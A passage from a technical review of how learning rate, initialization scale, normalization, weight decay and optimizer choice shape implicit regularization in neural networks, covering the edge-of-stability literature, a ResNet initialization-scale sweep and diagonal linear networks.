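The expansion breaks down as hS grows, as the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere, shows. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − hS at each step, while the modified flow multiplies it by exp(−hS − (hS)²/2). At hS = 0.1, gradient descent's factor is 0.9000 and the modified flow's is 0.9003, which is closer than the original gradient flow's 0.9048. At hS = 1.9, gradient descent's factor is −0.9 and the modified flow's is 0.02.

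Higher-order corrections do not fix this. They are the terms of the power series for log(1 − hS), which converges only while hS is below 1. When hS is between 1 and 2, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step, which no smooth flow along a line can do. Smith and colleagues also note that their series does not converge when the learning rate is close to instability. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different flow, built from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian, that can oscillate and diverge as gradient descent does.

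### The stability limit

Large steps could also regularize by making sharp minima unstable, as the same quadratic shows. If S is greater than 2/h, then 1 − hS is below −1, and each jump across the minimum is longer than the last. With many weights, this happens along every eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue exceeds 2/h. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with sharpness above 2/h, because almost any small displacement grows. The limit is 200 for h = 0.01 and 100 for h = 0.02. In the two-weight example, the solution that gradient flow finds becomes unstable once h exceeds about 0.203.

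Unlike the gradient penalty, this limit applies at the solutions themselves. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) argues that the limit better explains where training ends, both for this reason and because the modified flow is accurate only for a limited time.

They also proved that SGD with one example per batch faces a stricter limit, which applies to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at an interpolating solution, not just to the largest. A minimum with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 has sharpness 1, but its eigenvalues sum to 1,000. At a learning rate of h = 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can stay at this minimum but SGD cannot. For two-layer ReLU networks, either limit bounds a norm of the weights that controls the gap between training and test error. In diagonal linear networks, the limit for gradient descent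 is too weak to ensure good predictions.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness limit of 2/h affects training only if training would otherwise reach sharper regions. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it usually would. Sharpness tends to keep rising while it is below 2/h, a pattern they named progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to imitate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The learning rate would have to be below about 0.0009 for that peak to stay under the limit.

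At larger learning rates, the sharpness rises to 2/h and then hovers at or just above it. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability. In one run they trained at h = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had been limiting it. They did not claim that lower sharpness improves predictions.

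Damian, Nichani and Lee later explained why training at the edge does not diverge. Suppose that the weights oscillate around a point along the top eigenvector u, with displacement x. The gradient is then approximately

∇L + xSu + (x²/2)∇S,

where S is now the sharpness and ∇S its gradient with respect to the weights. The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term does not, because x² is never negative, so the oscillation steadily pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below 2/h, the oscillation dies down and progressive sharpening resumes.

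Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derived the value 2/h from the total fall in the loss. If d_k is the k-th step and r_k is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then

L(w₀) − L(w_K) = ½ Σ‖d_k‖²(2/h − r_k), summing over the first K steps.

The loss can fall only by a finite amount. If it also never rises above some fixed value, and the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average curvature along the steps must approach 2/h, where h is the learning rate. At a small enough learning rate, that sum stays finite because the steps shrink toward zero too soon, and the sharpness never reaches 2/h, as in some of the 2021 runs.

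In full-batch training, the gradient penalty probably accounts for only a small part of what a large learning rate does. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found that adding the penalty to gradient flow brought it slightly closer to gradient descent while training was stable, but did not do so at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between the two arises. They could predict gradient descent's path there by averaging over the oscillations.

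### Test accuracy beyond the stability limit

In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) tested whether crossing the stability limit improves predictions. They used full-batch gradient descent, which excludes batch noise as an explanation, and trained networks until they classified more than 99.99% of the training images correctly. They tried a wide range of learning rates, with five initializations each, for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and a small VGG network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on new images was nearly flat below the limit, rose sharply beyond it, and fell again at the largest rates. The gain was smaller on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

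They then trained larger networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a fixed set of 500,000 made by cropping and flipping them. Accuracy on new images (in percent) rose with the learning rate:

| Network and training set | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 | h = 1.6 | h = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 50,000 images | 67.09 | 70.53 | 72.70 | 73.56 |
| VGG19, 500,000 images | 78.12 | 81.73 | 84.01 | 84.07 |
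| ResNet20, 500,000 images | 83.66 | 86.06 | 86.95 | 87.32 |

Training diverged at h = 6.4. Wang and Roberts did not compute the stability limit for these larger runs, so only the smaller experiments show that the gain begins at that limit. The length of time spent at the large rate also mattered. When they cut the rate as soon as the ResNet reached 90% training accuracy, the result for h = 3.2 fell from 87.32% to 84.98%.

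People usually start with a large learning rate and lower it later. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) asked how large the starting rate should be. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, holding the norm of the weights fixed so that it could not change the effective learning rate. After training at a constant rate, they either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights from several points in training.

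Training converged at low starting learning rates and did no better than guessing at the highest. In between, the loss settled at a noisy level without converging. Only the lower part of this middle range, just above the convergence threshold, consistently gave the best final accuracy. After a start in that lower part, every small rate tested led to equally good solutions. Networks trained with these starting rates also relied on fewer features of the data, mainly the relevant ones. Higher starting rates lost these advantages, though gradually lowering the rate could recover some of the accuracy.

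Wang and Roberts, by contrast, recommend rates close to divergence. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and Roberts compared networks that had fitted the training data at a constant rate, while Sadrtdinov and colleagues also included starting rates at which training would never converge. In both studies, raising the rate helps only up to a point, so larger rates regularize more over at most part of the range.

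### Whether flatness is the reason

A larger learning rate can lower sharpness and improve accuracy without the lower sharpness causing the improvement. When Wang and Roberts held the learning rate fixed and varied the initialization, sharpness did not always distinguish better networks from worse ones. They consider it possible that sharpness does not affect accuracy at all. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that one can change a network's sharpness arbitrarily without changing its predictions, as in the two-weight example.

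*Flatland* (2026) argues for a weaker claim, that flat minima may be better on average. It cites the success of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that deliberately seeks flat regions, and reports that the largest learning rates that still converge often reach the lowest sharpness possible. In the single-seed experiments of *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), raising the learning rate h from 0.001 to 0.05 on MNIST reduced a variant of sharpness from about 73,100 to 168 and raised test accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, a rate of 0.1 gave low sharpness but poor accuracy because training was unstable.

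The effect of a large learning rate also depends on the loss function. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, a network can reduce sharpness just by becoming more confident, since the loss flattens out for confident correct answers. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that some interpolating solutions are arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone doesn't guarantee generalization. A large learning rate can bring the sharpness down to 2/h by making the function smoother or merely more confident.

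SGD also does not always move towards flatter regions. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), the global minima range from flat to arbitrarily sharp, but SGD selects one particular sharpness. Sharpness therefore rises or falls during training depending on where training starts.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, examined which training examples benefit from training at the edge of stability. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When a run reached the edge, they split it into two copies, one that kept its learning rate and one that halved it and left the edge for a while. In the copy that stayed at the edge, the loss fell faster on artificially extreme images and on images with deliberately wrong labels, but more slowly on typical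 images and on those near the boundary between the classes. Fitting wrong labels faster is the opposite of what one would want from regularization. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

### Flatter minima that predict worse

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, distinguish implicit bias from regularization, which the literature often treats as the same thing. An implicit bias is a tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others. In their usage, it explains regularization only once someone has shown how well the favoured solutions predict compared with the rest. Many papers call the bias alone "implicit regularization", and in that sense a larger learning rate can regularize more while making predictions worse.

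Their experiment shows this happening. A linear recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, updates a memory s, and predicts the next item:

s_{k+1} = W₁s_k + W₂y_k, with prediction W₃s_{k+1}.

If we unroll the memory, the item from i steps before the latest enters the prediction with weight W₃W₁ⁱW₂. Training on T steps determines only the first T of these products. Kamber and Parhi gave the network a 128-dimensional memory, large enough to store every training sequence in full. In this setting, all global minima of the training loss make the same predictions up to step T but can differ arbitrarily after that.

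The data came from a simulated noisy linear system that produced two numbers per step. The researchers trained on 16,384 sequences with T equal to 4, 8 or 16, using full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights at each learning rate. They stopped when the loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of its minimum, then tested the networks on sequences of 10,000 steps.

At learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed below the edge of stability, and the networks predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor. Every run that ended at the edge failed on longer sequences. Among these, runs with larger learning rates reached flatter minima and predicted worse.

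The failures came from the eigenvalues of W₁ that affect the predictions. If the largest of these exceeds 1 in absolute value, the influence of old items grows exponentially. An eigenvalue of 1.01 multiplies its component by only 1.17 over 16 steps, but by about 10⁴³ over 10,000. Larger learning rates at the edge led to larger eigenvalues. Kamber and Parhi suspect, but have not proved, that the flattest minimum available for a given largest eigenvalue gets flatter as that eigenvalue grows. If so, a lower sharpness limit would exclude the small eigenvalues that generalize best.

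Because the minima do not differ at all within the training length, the experiment isolates the effect of flatness unusually well but cannot show how flatness affects ordinary test accuracy. It also covers only a one-layer linear model on simulated data. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that larger learning rates helped transformers with longer sequences, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the architecture or the task.

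## When training erases the effect of the initial scale

Most of the theory so far describes gradient flow without weight decay, normalization layers or an adaptive optimizer. Ordinary training uses at least two of these, and according to the third position they remove almost all of the initial scale's influence on the final predictions. The strongest evidence for this is an experiment that Das and colleagues published in May 2026.

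### A sweep over 25 initial scales

They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 10,000 for validation. Each weight started with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit, so σ = 1 is close to common practice. They combined 25 values of σ, from 0.1 to 2.5, with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell. For each run, they tested the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. They then measured the gap in mean test accuracy between the best and worst scales, which they call initialization memory.

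With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ = 2.5. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% at both values of σ.

The gap was much smaller with adaptive optimizers, which rescale the gradient before each step. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, and Muon evens out the singular values of each matrix's update. At the same batch size, the gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam had no weight decay, so weight decay does not explain the smaller gap. Adaptive optimizers also brought the weights of all the networks to a similar final length, whereas with SGD, networks that started with longer weights ended with longer ones.

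Adam's gap at batch size 16 was only 1.6 points, but the networks were selected at their lowest validation loss, which came early in training, when they had fitted only about 95% of their training images. The gap was also small after all 300 epochs, when validation accuracy was 87.9% at σ = 0.1 and 88.6% at σ = 2.5.

Results for deeper networks are harder to interpret. The gap for ResNet-56 with SGD was 24.2 points at batch size 128, but at σ = 2.5 the network failed to train, fitting only 61% of its training images. The gap is therefore not evidence of a preference among interpolating solutions.

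### Changes that close the gap for SGD

Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the accuracy gap between initialization scales almost unchanged. With a constant learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 16 and one seed, accuracy across five scales still ranged from 88.0% down to 66.1%. At batch size 128, raising the learning rate to 0.1 reduced the gap to 8.1 points, and also adding weight decay reduced it to less than one point.

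Das and colleagues also tried a standard, well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), and randomly cropped and flipped images. At batch size 128, test accuracy was 94.2%, the highest in the study, at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5.

The successful recipes raised accuracy at every initial scale to at least the level plain SGD reached from small weights. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, strong weight decay and a batch size of 128, accuracy was between 88.4% and 88.7% at every scale, compared with 85.0% for plain SGD from the smallest weights. These results are consistent with the claim that small initial weights help under weaker training, and they show that other parts of the recipe can make up for starting with large ones.

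### When the output ignores the length of the weights

Part of the explanation is that these networks use batch normalization, which subtracts the batch mean from each unit's signal and divides by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c multiplies both the signal and its standard deviation by c, so the normalized signal stays the same. The network is therefore homogeneous of degree D = 0 in these weights, and larger weights cannot push it into the kernel regime by enlarging its output the way they do when D is 2 or more.

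They do change the gradient. If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, differentiating with respect to w gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

Let ρ be the length of w and u = w/ρ its direction. One step of gradient descent then leads to

w − h∇L(w) = ρ·(u − (h/ρ²)∇L(u)).

Since only the direction of the weights affects the output, the network learns as if its weights had length 1 and its learning rate were h/ρ², called the effective learning rate. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2.5 makes ρ 25 times larger and the effective rate 625 times smaller. A learning rate of 0.001 at σ = 2.5 therefore turns the weights as slowly as a rate of 0.0000016 at σ = 0.1.

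Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, concluded that the effects of the initial scale and the initial learning rate are indistinguishable in such networks. Without weight decay, if the initial weights are c times longer and the learning rate is c² times higher, the direction of the weights follows the same path.

In the experiments by Das and colleagues, σ = 1 with h = 0.1 should give the same test accuracy as σ = 0.1 with h = 0.001. The accuracies were 84.8% and 85.0% at batch size 128, and 81.1% and 88.1% at batch size 16, where the networks trained at the higher rate fitted only about 91% of their training images. The mismatch may arise because the output layer has no normalization after it, so the hundredfold increase in learning rate affects it in full.

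Much of the damage from large initial weights in this experiment may therefore come from a learning rate that was too low for them.

### How training changes the length

The length also changes during training. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w · ∇L(w) = 0. Every step is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem ρ² grows by h²‖∇L(u)‖²/ρ², and ρ⁴ grows by about 2h²‖∇L(u)‖². Suppose that the gradient is mostly noise from the choice of batch, so that its mean square is V/b for batch size b. If V stays roughly constant, then after K steps

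ρ⁴ ≈ ρ₀⁴ + 2V·(Kh²/b),

where ρ₀ is the initial length. The initial length stops mattering once the second term is much larger than the first. But ρ₀⁴ is about 390,000 times larger at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 0.1, so a network that starts with large weights needs far more steps to reach that point.

Weight decay speeds this up by multiplying the weights by 1 − hλ at every step, where λ is its strength. The length settles where shrinkage balances growth, and the effective learning rate there is

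h/ρ² = √(2hλb/V),

which does not depend on ρ₀. Li and colleagues conjectured that the function the network computes also settles into an equilibrium that depends only on the product hλ, whatever came before, and that this takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(hλ). For the tuned recipe, 1/(hλ) is 1/(0.1 × 0.0005) = 20,000 steps, and training lasted about 62,500. Momentum makes the effective steps larger still.

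The conjecture is about the function the network computes, not its individual weights. Li and colleagues point out that averaging the weights of two networks from the same run can raise test accuracy, while averaging the weights of networks from different initializations does not, so the weights still depend on the initialization.

Weight decay also keeps training from stopping once the network has fitted the data. The gradient is then small, so decay shrinks the weights and the effective learning rate rises until training reaches the edge of stability. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, normalization and weight decay. The network fitted every training image after about 680 steps, with 69.1% test accuracy. Test accuracy rose only to 72.0% over the next 47,000 steps,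 then reached 84.3% after a period of instability. This delayed generalization did not happen without either normalization or weight decay.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues propose that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how far a network has forgotten its initial scale. For K steps at a constant learning rate, they suggest three others:

- Kh²/b for the noise and finite steps of SGD
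- λKh for weight decay
- Kh for adaptive optimizers

When the learning rate varies, sums over the steps replace these products.

They derive the clocks from linear networks. The simplest is the two-weight model ab from the previous section. Gradient flow preserves D = a² − b², so D retains information about the initial weights, and a gradient descent step changes D only by an amount of order h². Weight decay multiplies D by (1 − hλ)² at each step, or by about exp(−2λKh) over K steps.

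Adaptive optimizers act faster because they give the two weights different step sizes. If r is the prediction error, and the optimizer multiplies the step for a by p and the step for b by q, then D changes by

−2h·r·ab·(p − q) + terms of order h².

The first term is zero when p = q, as in plain gradient descent. When p and q differ, D can change in proportion to h rather than h², and at h = 0.001, h is 1,000 times as large as h².

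Adaptive optimizers have a further advantage in normalized layers. Longer weights have smaller gradients there, but Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so the length of its steps hardly depends on the weight norm ρ. Weights that are 25 times longer therefore change direction about 25 times more slowly under Adam, rather than 625 times more slowly as under gradient descent.

Training for 5,000 epochs had so little effect because the SGD clock, Kh²/b, barely advanced. With 40,000 images and a batch size of b = 128, 300 epochs are about K = 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of h = 0.001, the clock reaches 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. With a batch size of 16 and h = 0.01, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the gap there was 9.7 points. Reaching 4.7 with the original settings would take about 1.9 million epochs.

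The weight-decay clock can be tested more closely, because Das and colleagues tried many combinations of h and λ. These are their gaps at batch size 128, mostly from single seeds:

| h | λ | λKh | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
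| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 47 | 0.3 |

Different settings with the same value of λKh gave similar gaps, and most of the gap disappeared between 0.94 and 4.7. The simple theory predicts a change in about this range. Decay alone multiplies the length of the weights by exp(−λKh), but because the learning rate falls during training, the effective λKh is roughly half the value in the table. At 0.94 the weights would shrink to about 62% of their initial length, and at 4.7 to about 9%, which would bring σ = 2.5 down to 0.23.

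The clock for adaptive optimizers also orders the results correctly. With Adam, the gap grew as Kh fell, from 1.6 points at batch size 16 (Kh of about 750) to 4.3 points at 128 (about 94) and 5.3 points at 256 (about 47).

Das and colleagues treat the clocks as a way of organizing their results, not as a theorem about ResNets. One weakness is that the clocks count steps regardless of the gradient's size. In one demonstration, they trained two weights with full-batch Adam from D = −35. D moved only to about −27, because the gradient vanished once the model fitted its target. When different batches had different targets, the gradient never vanished for good, and D went to about zero. A network that fits every training image is closer to the first case, so the clock for SGD without weight decay may overstate the effect of late steps.

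### Sparse solutions without tiny weights

Weight normalization writes a weight vector as g·v, where v has length 1, and trains the length g and the direction v separately. *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (Wu, Dobriban and colleagues, 2019) analyses it for linear regression with fewer equations than unknowns.

Weight normalization can change the part of v that the equations leave unconstrained, which plain gradient flow cannot do. With weight normalization, this part stays proportional to exp(−g²/2c), so it shrinks as the length g grows. Here c is the learning rate for the length divided by the learning rate for the direction.

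The single equation x₁ = 1 in two unknowns leaves x₂ free, so the shortest solution is (1, 0). From (0, 0.5), plain gradient flow ends at (1, 0.5). Weight normalization with c = 0.1 ends much closer to the shortest solution, at about (1, 0.02), because the vector turns towards (1, 0) before it grows much. With c = 1 the vector grows too early and ends at about (1, 0.66), farther from (1, 0) than plain gradient flow.

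Wu and colleagues warn that the method can also backfire when the vector starts too long. From (2, 0.5) with c = 0.1, the method reduces x₁ mainly by turning the vector instead of shrinking it, and ends at about (1, 1.73).

Chou, Rauhut and Ward (2024), in *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization*, applied the same idea to diagonal linear networks, where plain gradient flow may need extremely small weights to find the sparse ℓ1 solution. For a two-layer version with nonnegative coefficients, they bounded how far the ℓ1 norm of the solution can exceed its minimum. The bound is the same as for plain gradient flow from weights m times smaller, where

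m = (g₀/R)·exp((R² − g₀²)/2c).

Here g₀ is the initial length of the weight vector and R is the square root of the smallest ℓ2 norm among the interpolating solutions. The result requires g₀ to be between √c and R. For R = 1 and g₀ = 0.5, m is about 21 at c = 0.1 and about 70 million at c = 0.02.

In their simulations with an initial scale of 0.1, the error of plain gradient descent was more than 100,000 times that of weight normalization. However, a very small c makes training numerically unstable, and the theorem assumes that the coefficients can all increase together, in some proportion, without changing the predictions on the training data.

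Weight normalization strengthens the preference for sparse solutions that small initial weights produce, so larger initial weights lead to nearly the same solution as small ones.

### What the ResNet experiments leave open

Das and colleagues tested the tuned recipe at only two scales, 0.1 and 2.5. Accuracy was equal at both, but a scale in between could still do better. Yeom and colleagues found an intermediate optimum when they varied an output multiplier in similar networks. The recipe was also unreliable at batch size 16, where some runs nearly diverged and mean accuracy at σ = 0.1 was only 86.5%.

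The study scaled the weight matrices of every layer by the same factor, so it does not cover the relative scale of different layers. It also did not include networks without normalization, where the argument about effective learning rates does not apply. Scaling the output layer also complicates the results, because a larger σ makes the initial outputs larger. Mehta and colleagues showed that large random outputs can by themselves harm test accuracy when the loss is cross-entropy.

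The tuned recipe also uses explicit weight decay and altered images. Its zero gap shows that the initial scale need not matter in practice, but the recipe does not rely on implicit regularization alone. Adam without weight decay is a better test of implicit regularization, and it still left a gap of about four points at batch size 128.

Two networks with equal accuracy can also misclassify different images. Das and colleagues cite 2026 work by Yao Tong and others, who could tell which random seed a language model had started from. That result is about the seed rather than the scale, but it shows that some trace of the initial weights can survive training.

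Work on other kinds of network also gives some support to the idea that a well-chosen learning rate can override what the initial weights alone would suggest. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) studied fully connected networks and language models with standard initial weights. Existing theory predicts that, as the width n grows, the learning rate must fall as 1/n to keep training stable, which would leave very wide networks in the kernel regime. In practice the best rate often falls only as about 1/√n, so a network 100 times wider needs a rate about 10 times lower, not 100 times. Haas and colleagues proved that cross-entropy can keep training stable at these higher rates, and that the hidden layers continue to learn features.

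### Why language models may still benefit

In June 2026, a month after the ResNet study, Hang and colleagues reported that smaller initial weights improved language-model pretraining. They dispute the common view that the effect of initialization disappears in large-scale training. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the language-model gains may partly reflect faster training, and Das and colleagues agree that initialization matters for how well and how fast a network trains. Training ResNet-9 with AdamW, the optimizer in the language-model experiments, also left a gap of 4.7 points.

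Another possible reason is that training may have ended before weight decay could erase much of the effect of the initial scale. The largest of the dense models, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens in batches of 512 sequences. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, as in the group's mixture-of-experts models, training took about 17,000 steps. At the peak learning rate of 0.0002, Kh is then about 3.4, compared with 94 for Adam in ResNet-9 at batch size 128. Hang and colleagues list no value for weight decay, but at a common setting of 0.1, λKh would be about 0.34. In ResNet-9, most of the gap remained at that value.

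On this estimate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had not trained long enough to erase the effect of its initial scale. The comparison is rough, because the clocks come from a different architecture and the initial scale also changes the balance between a transformer's embeddings and its layers. The full corpus from which Hang and colleagues drew their data has a trillion tokens, and one pass through it with the same settings would raise λKh to about 9.5. If the clocks apply to transformers, the advantage of small initial weights should shrink considerably over such a run.

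## Whether scale changes the strength of regularization or its kind

Saying that one initial scale "regularizes more" than another treats regularization as an amount. That is accurate for ridge regression, where the penalty has an adjustable coefficient. A network that fits its training data exactly has no such coefficient, and the same set of solutions can support either of the first two positions.

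### Why the size of the penalty does not matter

In a diagonal linear network, gradient flow converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest value of a function Q. Multiplying Q by 1,000 doesn't change which solution that is, because the solutions stay in the same order. The multiplier would matter only if Q were traded off against the loss, but every interpolating solution has zero loss.

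The size of Q changes a great deal with α. The middle column below gives the penalty on a single coefficient of 1. The last column divides that penalty by the penalty on two coefficients of 1/2, which gives the factor by which splitting the coefficient in two reduces the penalty.

| α | Penalty on one coefficient of 1 | Ratio to the penalty on two coefficients of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.21 | 1.09 |
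| 1 | 0.245 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 2.00 |

Between α = 1 and α = 10, the penalty falls about a hundredfold, as expected from its large-α form, Σβ_i²/(4α²). But the ratio hardly changes, and the solution of the earlier example, β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, moves only from (0.39, 0.80) to (0.40, 0.80). The factor 1/(4α²) is therefore not a regularization strength, since regularization would then have almost vanished by α = 10. Between α = 0.01 and α = 1, the ratio nearly doubles and the solution moves from (0.01, 0.995) to (0.39, 0.80).

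The tangent kernel leads to the same conclusion. Woodworth and colleagues give the kernel at initialization in this model as 8α² times the ordinary inner product of two inputs. Once α is large, then, raising α further only speeds up training.

### The comparison with ridge regression

Ridge regression on the same example minimizes

½(β₁ + 2β₂ − 2)² + (λ/2)(β₁² + β₂²),

and the solution is 2/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). At λ = 5 it is (0.2, 0.4), which predicts 1 instead of 2. At λ = 0.05 it is about (0.396, 0.792), which almost fits. Here λ is a strength in the ordinary sense, since more of it buys smaller coefficients at the cost of a worse fit.

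There is a well-known Bayesian reading of λ. If the coefficients have a Gaussian prior and the targets have Gaussian noise, the most probable coefficients are the ridge solution with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. A wider prior therefore means a weaker penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the best value for n examples and p coefficients, with the loss averaged over examples, as

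λ = σ²p/(r²n),

where σ² is here the noise variance and r² is the expected squared length of the true coefficient vector, so that r²/p is the prior variance of each coefficient.

The analogy between initialization scale and the width of a prior fails at an exact fit, which corresponds to zero noise. The formula then gives λ = 0, and the most probable solution is (0.4, 0.8), however wide the prior is. The analogy arises because random initial weights look like draws from a prior, and β²/(4α²) is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a Gaussian density with variance 2α². A larger α would then mean a wider prior and a weaker penalty.

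### The same solutions under different measures

One could still try to rank the scales by how simple their solutions are, as the next table does for β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The distance is measured in a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, and the last column is the quantity that weight decay penalizes.

| α | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Distance the weights travel | Sum of squared final weights |
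|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 400 |

By the ℓ1 norm, smaller initial weights regularize more. By the ℓ2 norm, larger ones do.

The distance the weights move from initialization keeps falling as α grows, even after the solution has stopped changing. For large α it is about ‖β‖₂/(2√2·α), because changing a coefficient by a small amount δ requires moving the weights by only δ/(2√2·α). This drop reflects how sensitive the output is to the weights. The networks at α = 10 and α = 100 compute almost the same function, so it would be odd to call the second one ten times more regularized because its weights moved about a tenth as far.

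The sum of squared weights gives the opposite ranking, but that ranking is equally uninformative when α is large. At α = 10, nearly all of the sum of 400 comes from the initial weights, which training barely changed.

Only two of the four measures, the norms, depend on the predictions alone. They give different results because they measure different kinds of simplicity, so choosing between them amounts to deciding in advance which position is right.

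### When strength has a meaning

The strength of regularization becomes meaningful again when training stops before it reaches an exact fit. For plain least squares started at zero, Ali and colleagues compared gradient flow stopped at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares solution, and gradient flow keeps 1 − exp(−ts). For s = 1 and t = 1, these fractions are 0.50 and 0.63. They proved that the expected squared error of the stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. Stopping earlier regularizes more. When the targets are noisy (σ² > 0), the best λ is above zero, so some regularization helps.

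Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, used this idea to measure implicit regularization. They treat the weights θ at which training stopped as if θ minimized the loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². The gradients of the loss and the penalty must then cancel, which makes it possible to solve for λ. In a regression with 1,000 examples and ten weights, the estimate decayed towards zero as training went on, closely matching the theory. At an interpolating solution the loss gradient is zero, so the method would return λ = 0 at every initial scale, even where the scale had determined which solution training reached.

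A single number can also be a poor summary before that point. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a ridge penalty to networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units. The penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient, and retraining with the penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

In diagonal networks, the initial scale does affect strength if the stopping time is fixed. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, studied networks whose coefficients start at a tiny size ε, which means weights of about √ε. He showed that the average of the coefficients up to time t approximately minimizes

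loss + (log(1/ε)/2t)·‖β‖₁.

This is the lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, and its penalty has an actual coefficient. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ doubles the coefficient at any given time. In the two-coefficient example, the lasso solution is zero while the coefficient is above 4, which is until t ≈ 1.2 for the larger ε and t ≈ 2.3 for the smaller. So smaller initial weights regularize more here in the ridge sense, though training twice as long cancels the difference.

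The result is exact in the limit of small ε if the lasso solution, divided by the penalty coefficient, changes in only one direction as the penalty weakens. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three equations and four coefficients. In the other cases the correspondence is approximate.

Explicit penalties have a strength by definition, but in a diagonal network part of their effect is to change the kind of regularization. Over a time T, weight decay of strength λ multiplies every weight by an extra factor of exp(−λT). If decay then stops and training continues to an exact fit, the network reaches the same solution as it would have without decay from initial weights of α·exp(−λT). With α = 1 and λT = 4.6, decay moves the solution from (0.39, 0.80) to (0.01, 0.995).

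Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) proved a general version of this lasting effect in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* and looked for it in transformers. They tracked the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm of the attention matrices. Rescaling a matrix doesn't change this ratio, so it reflects the kind of regularization rather than its strength. Stronger weight decay lowered the ratio. When they fine-tuned an image model for 300 epochs and turned weight decay off halfway, validation accuracy was in some cases more than 1% higher than with constant decay at a similar ratio.

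### Test error in the last stretch before an exact fit

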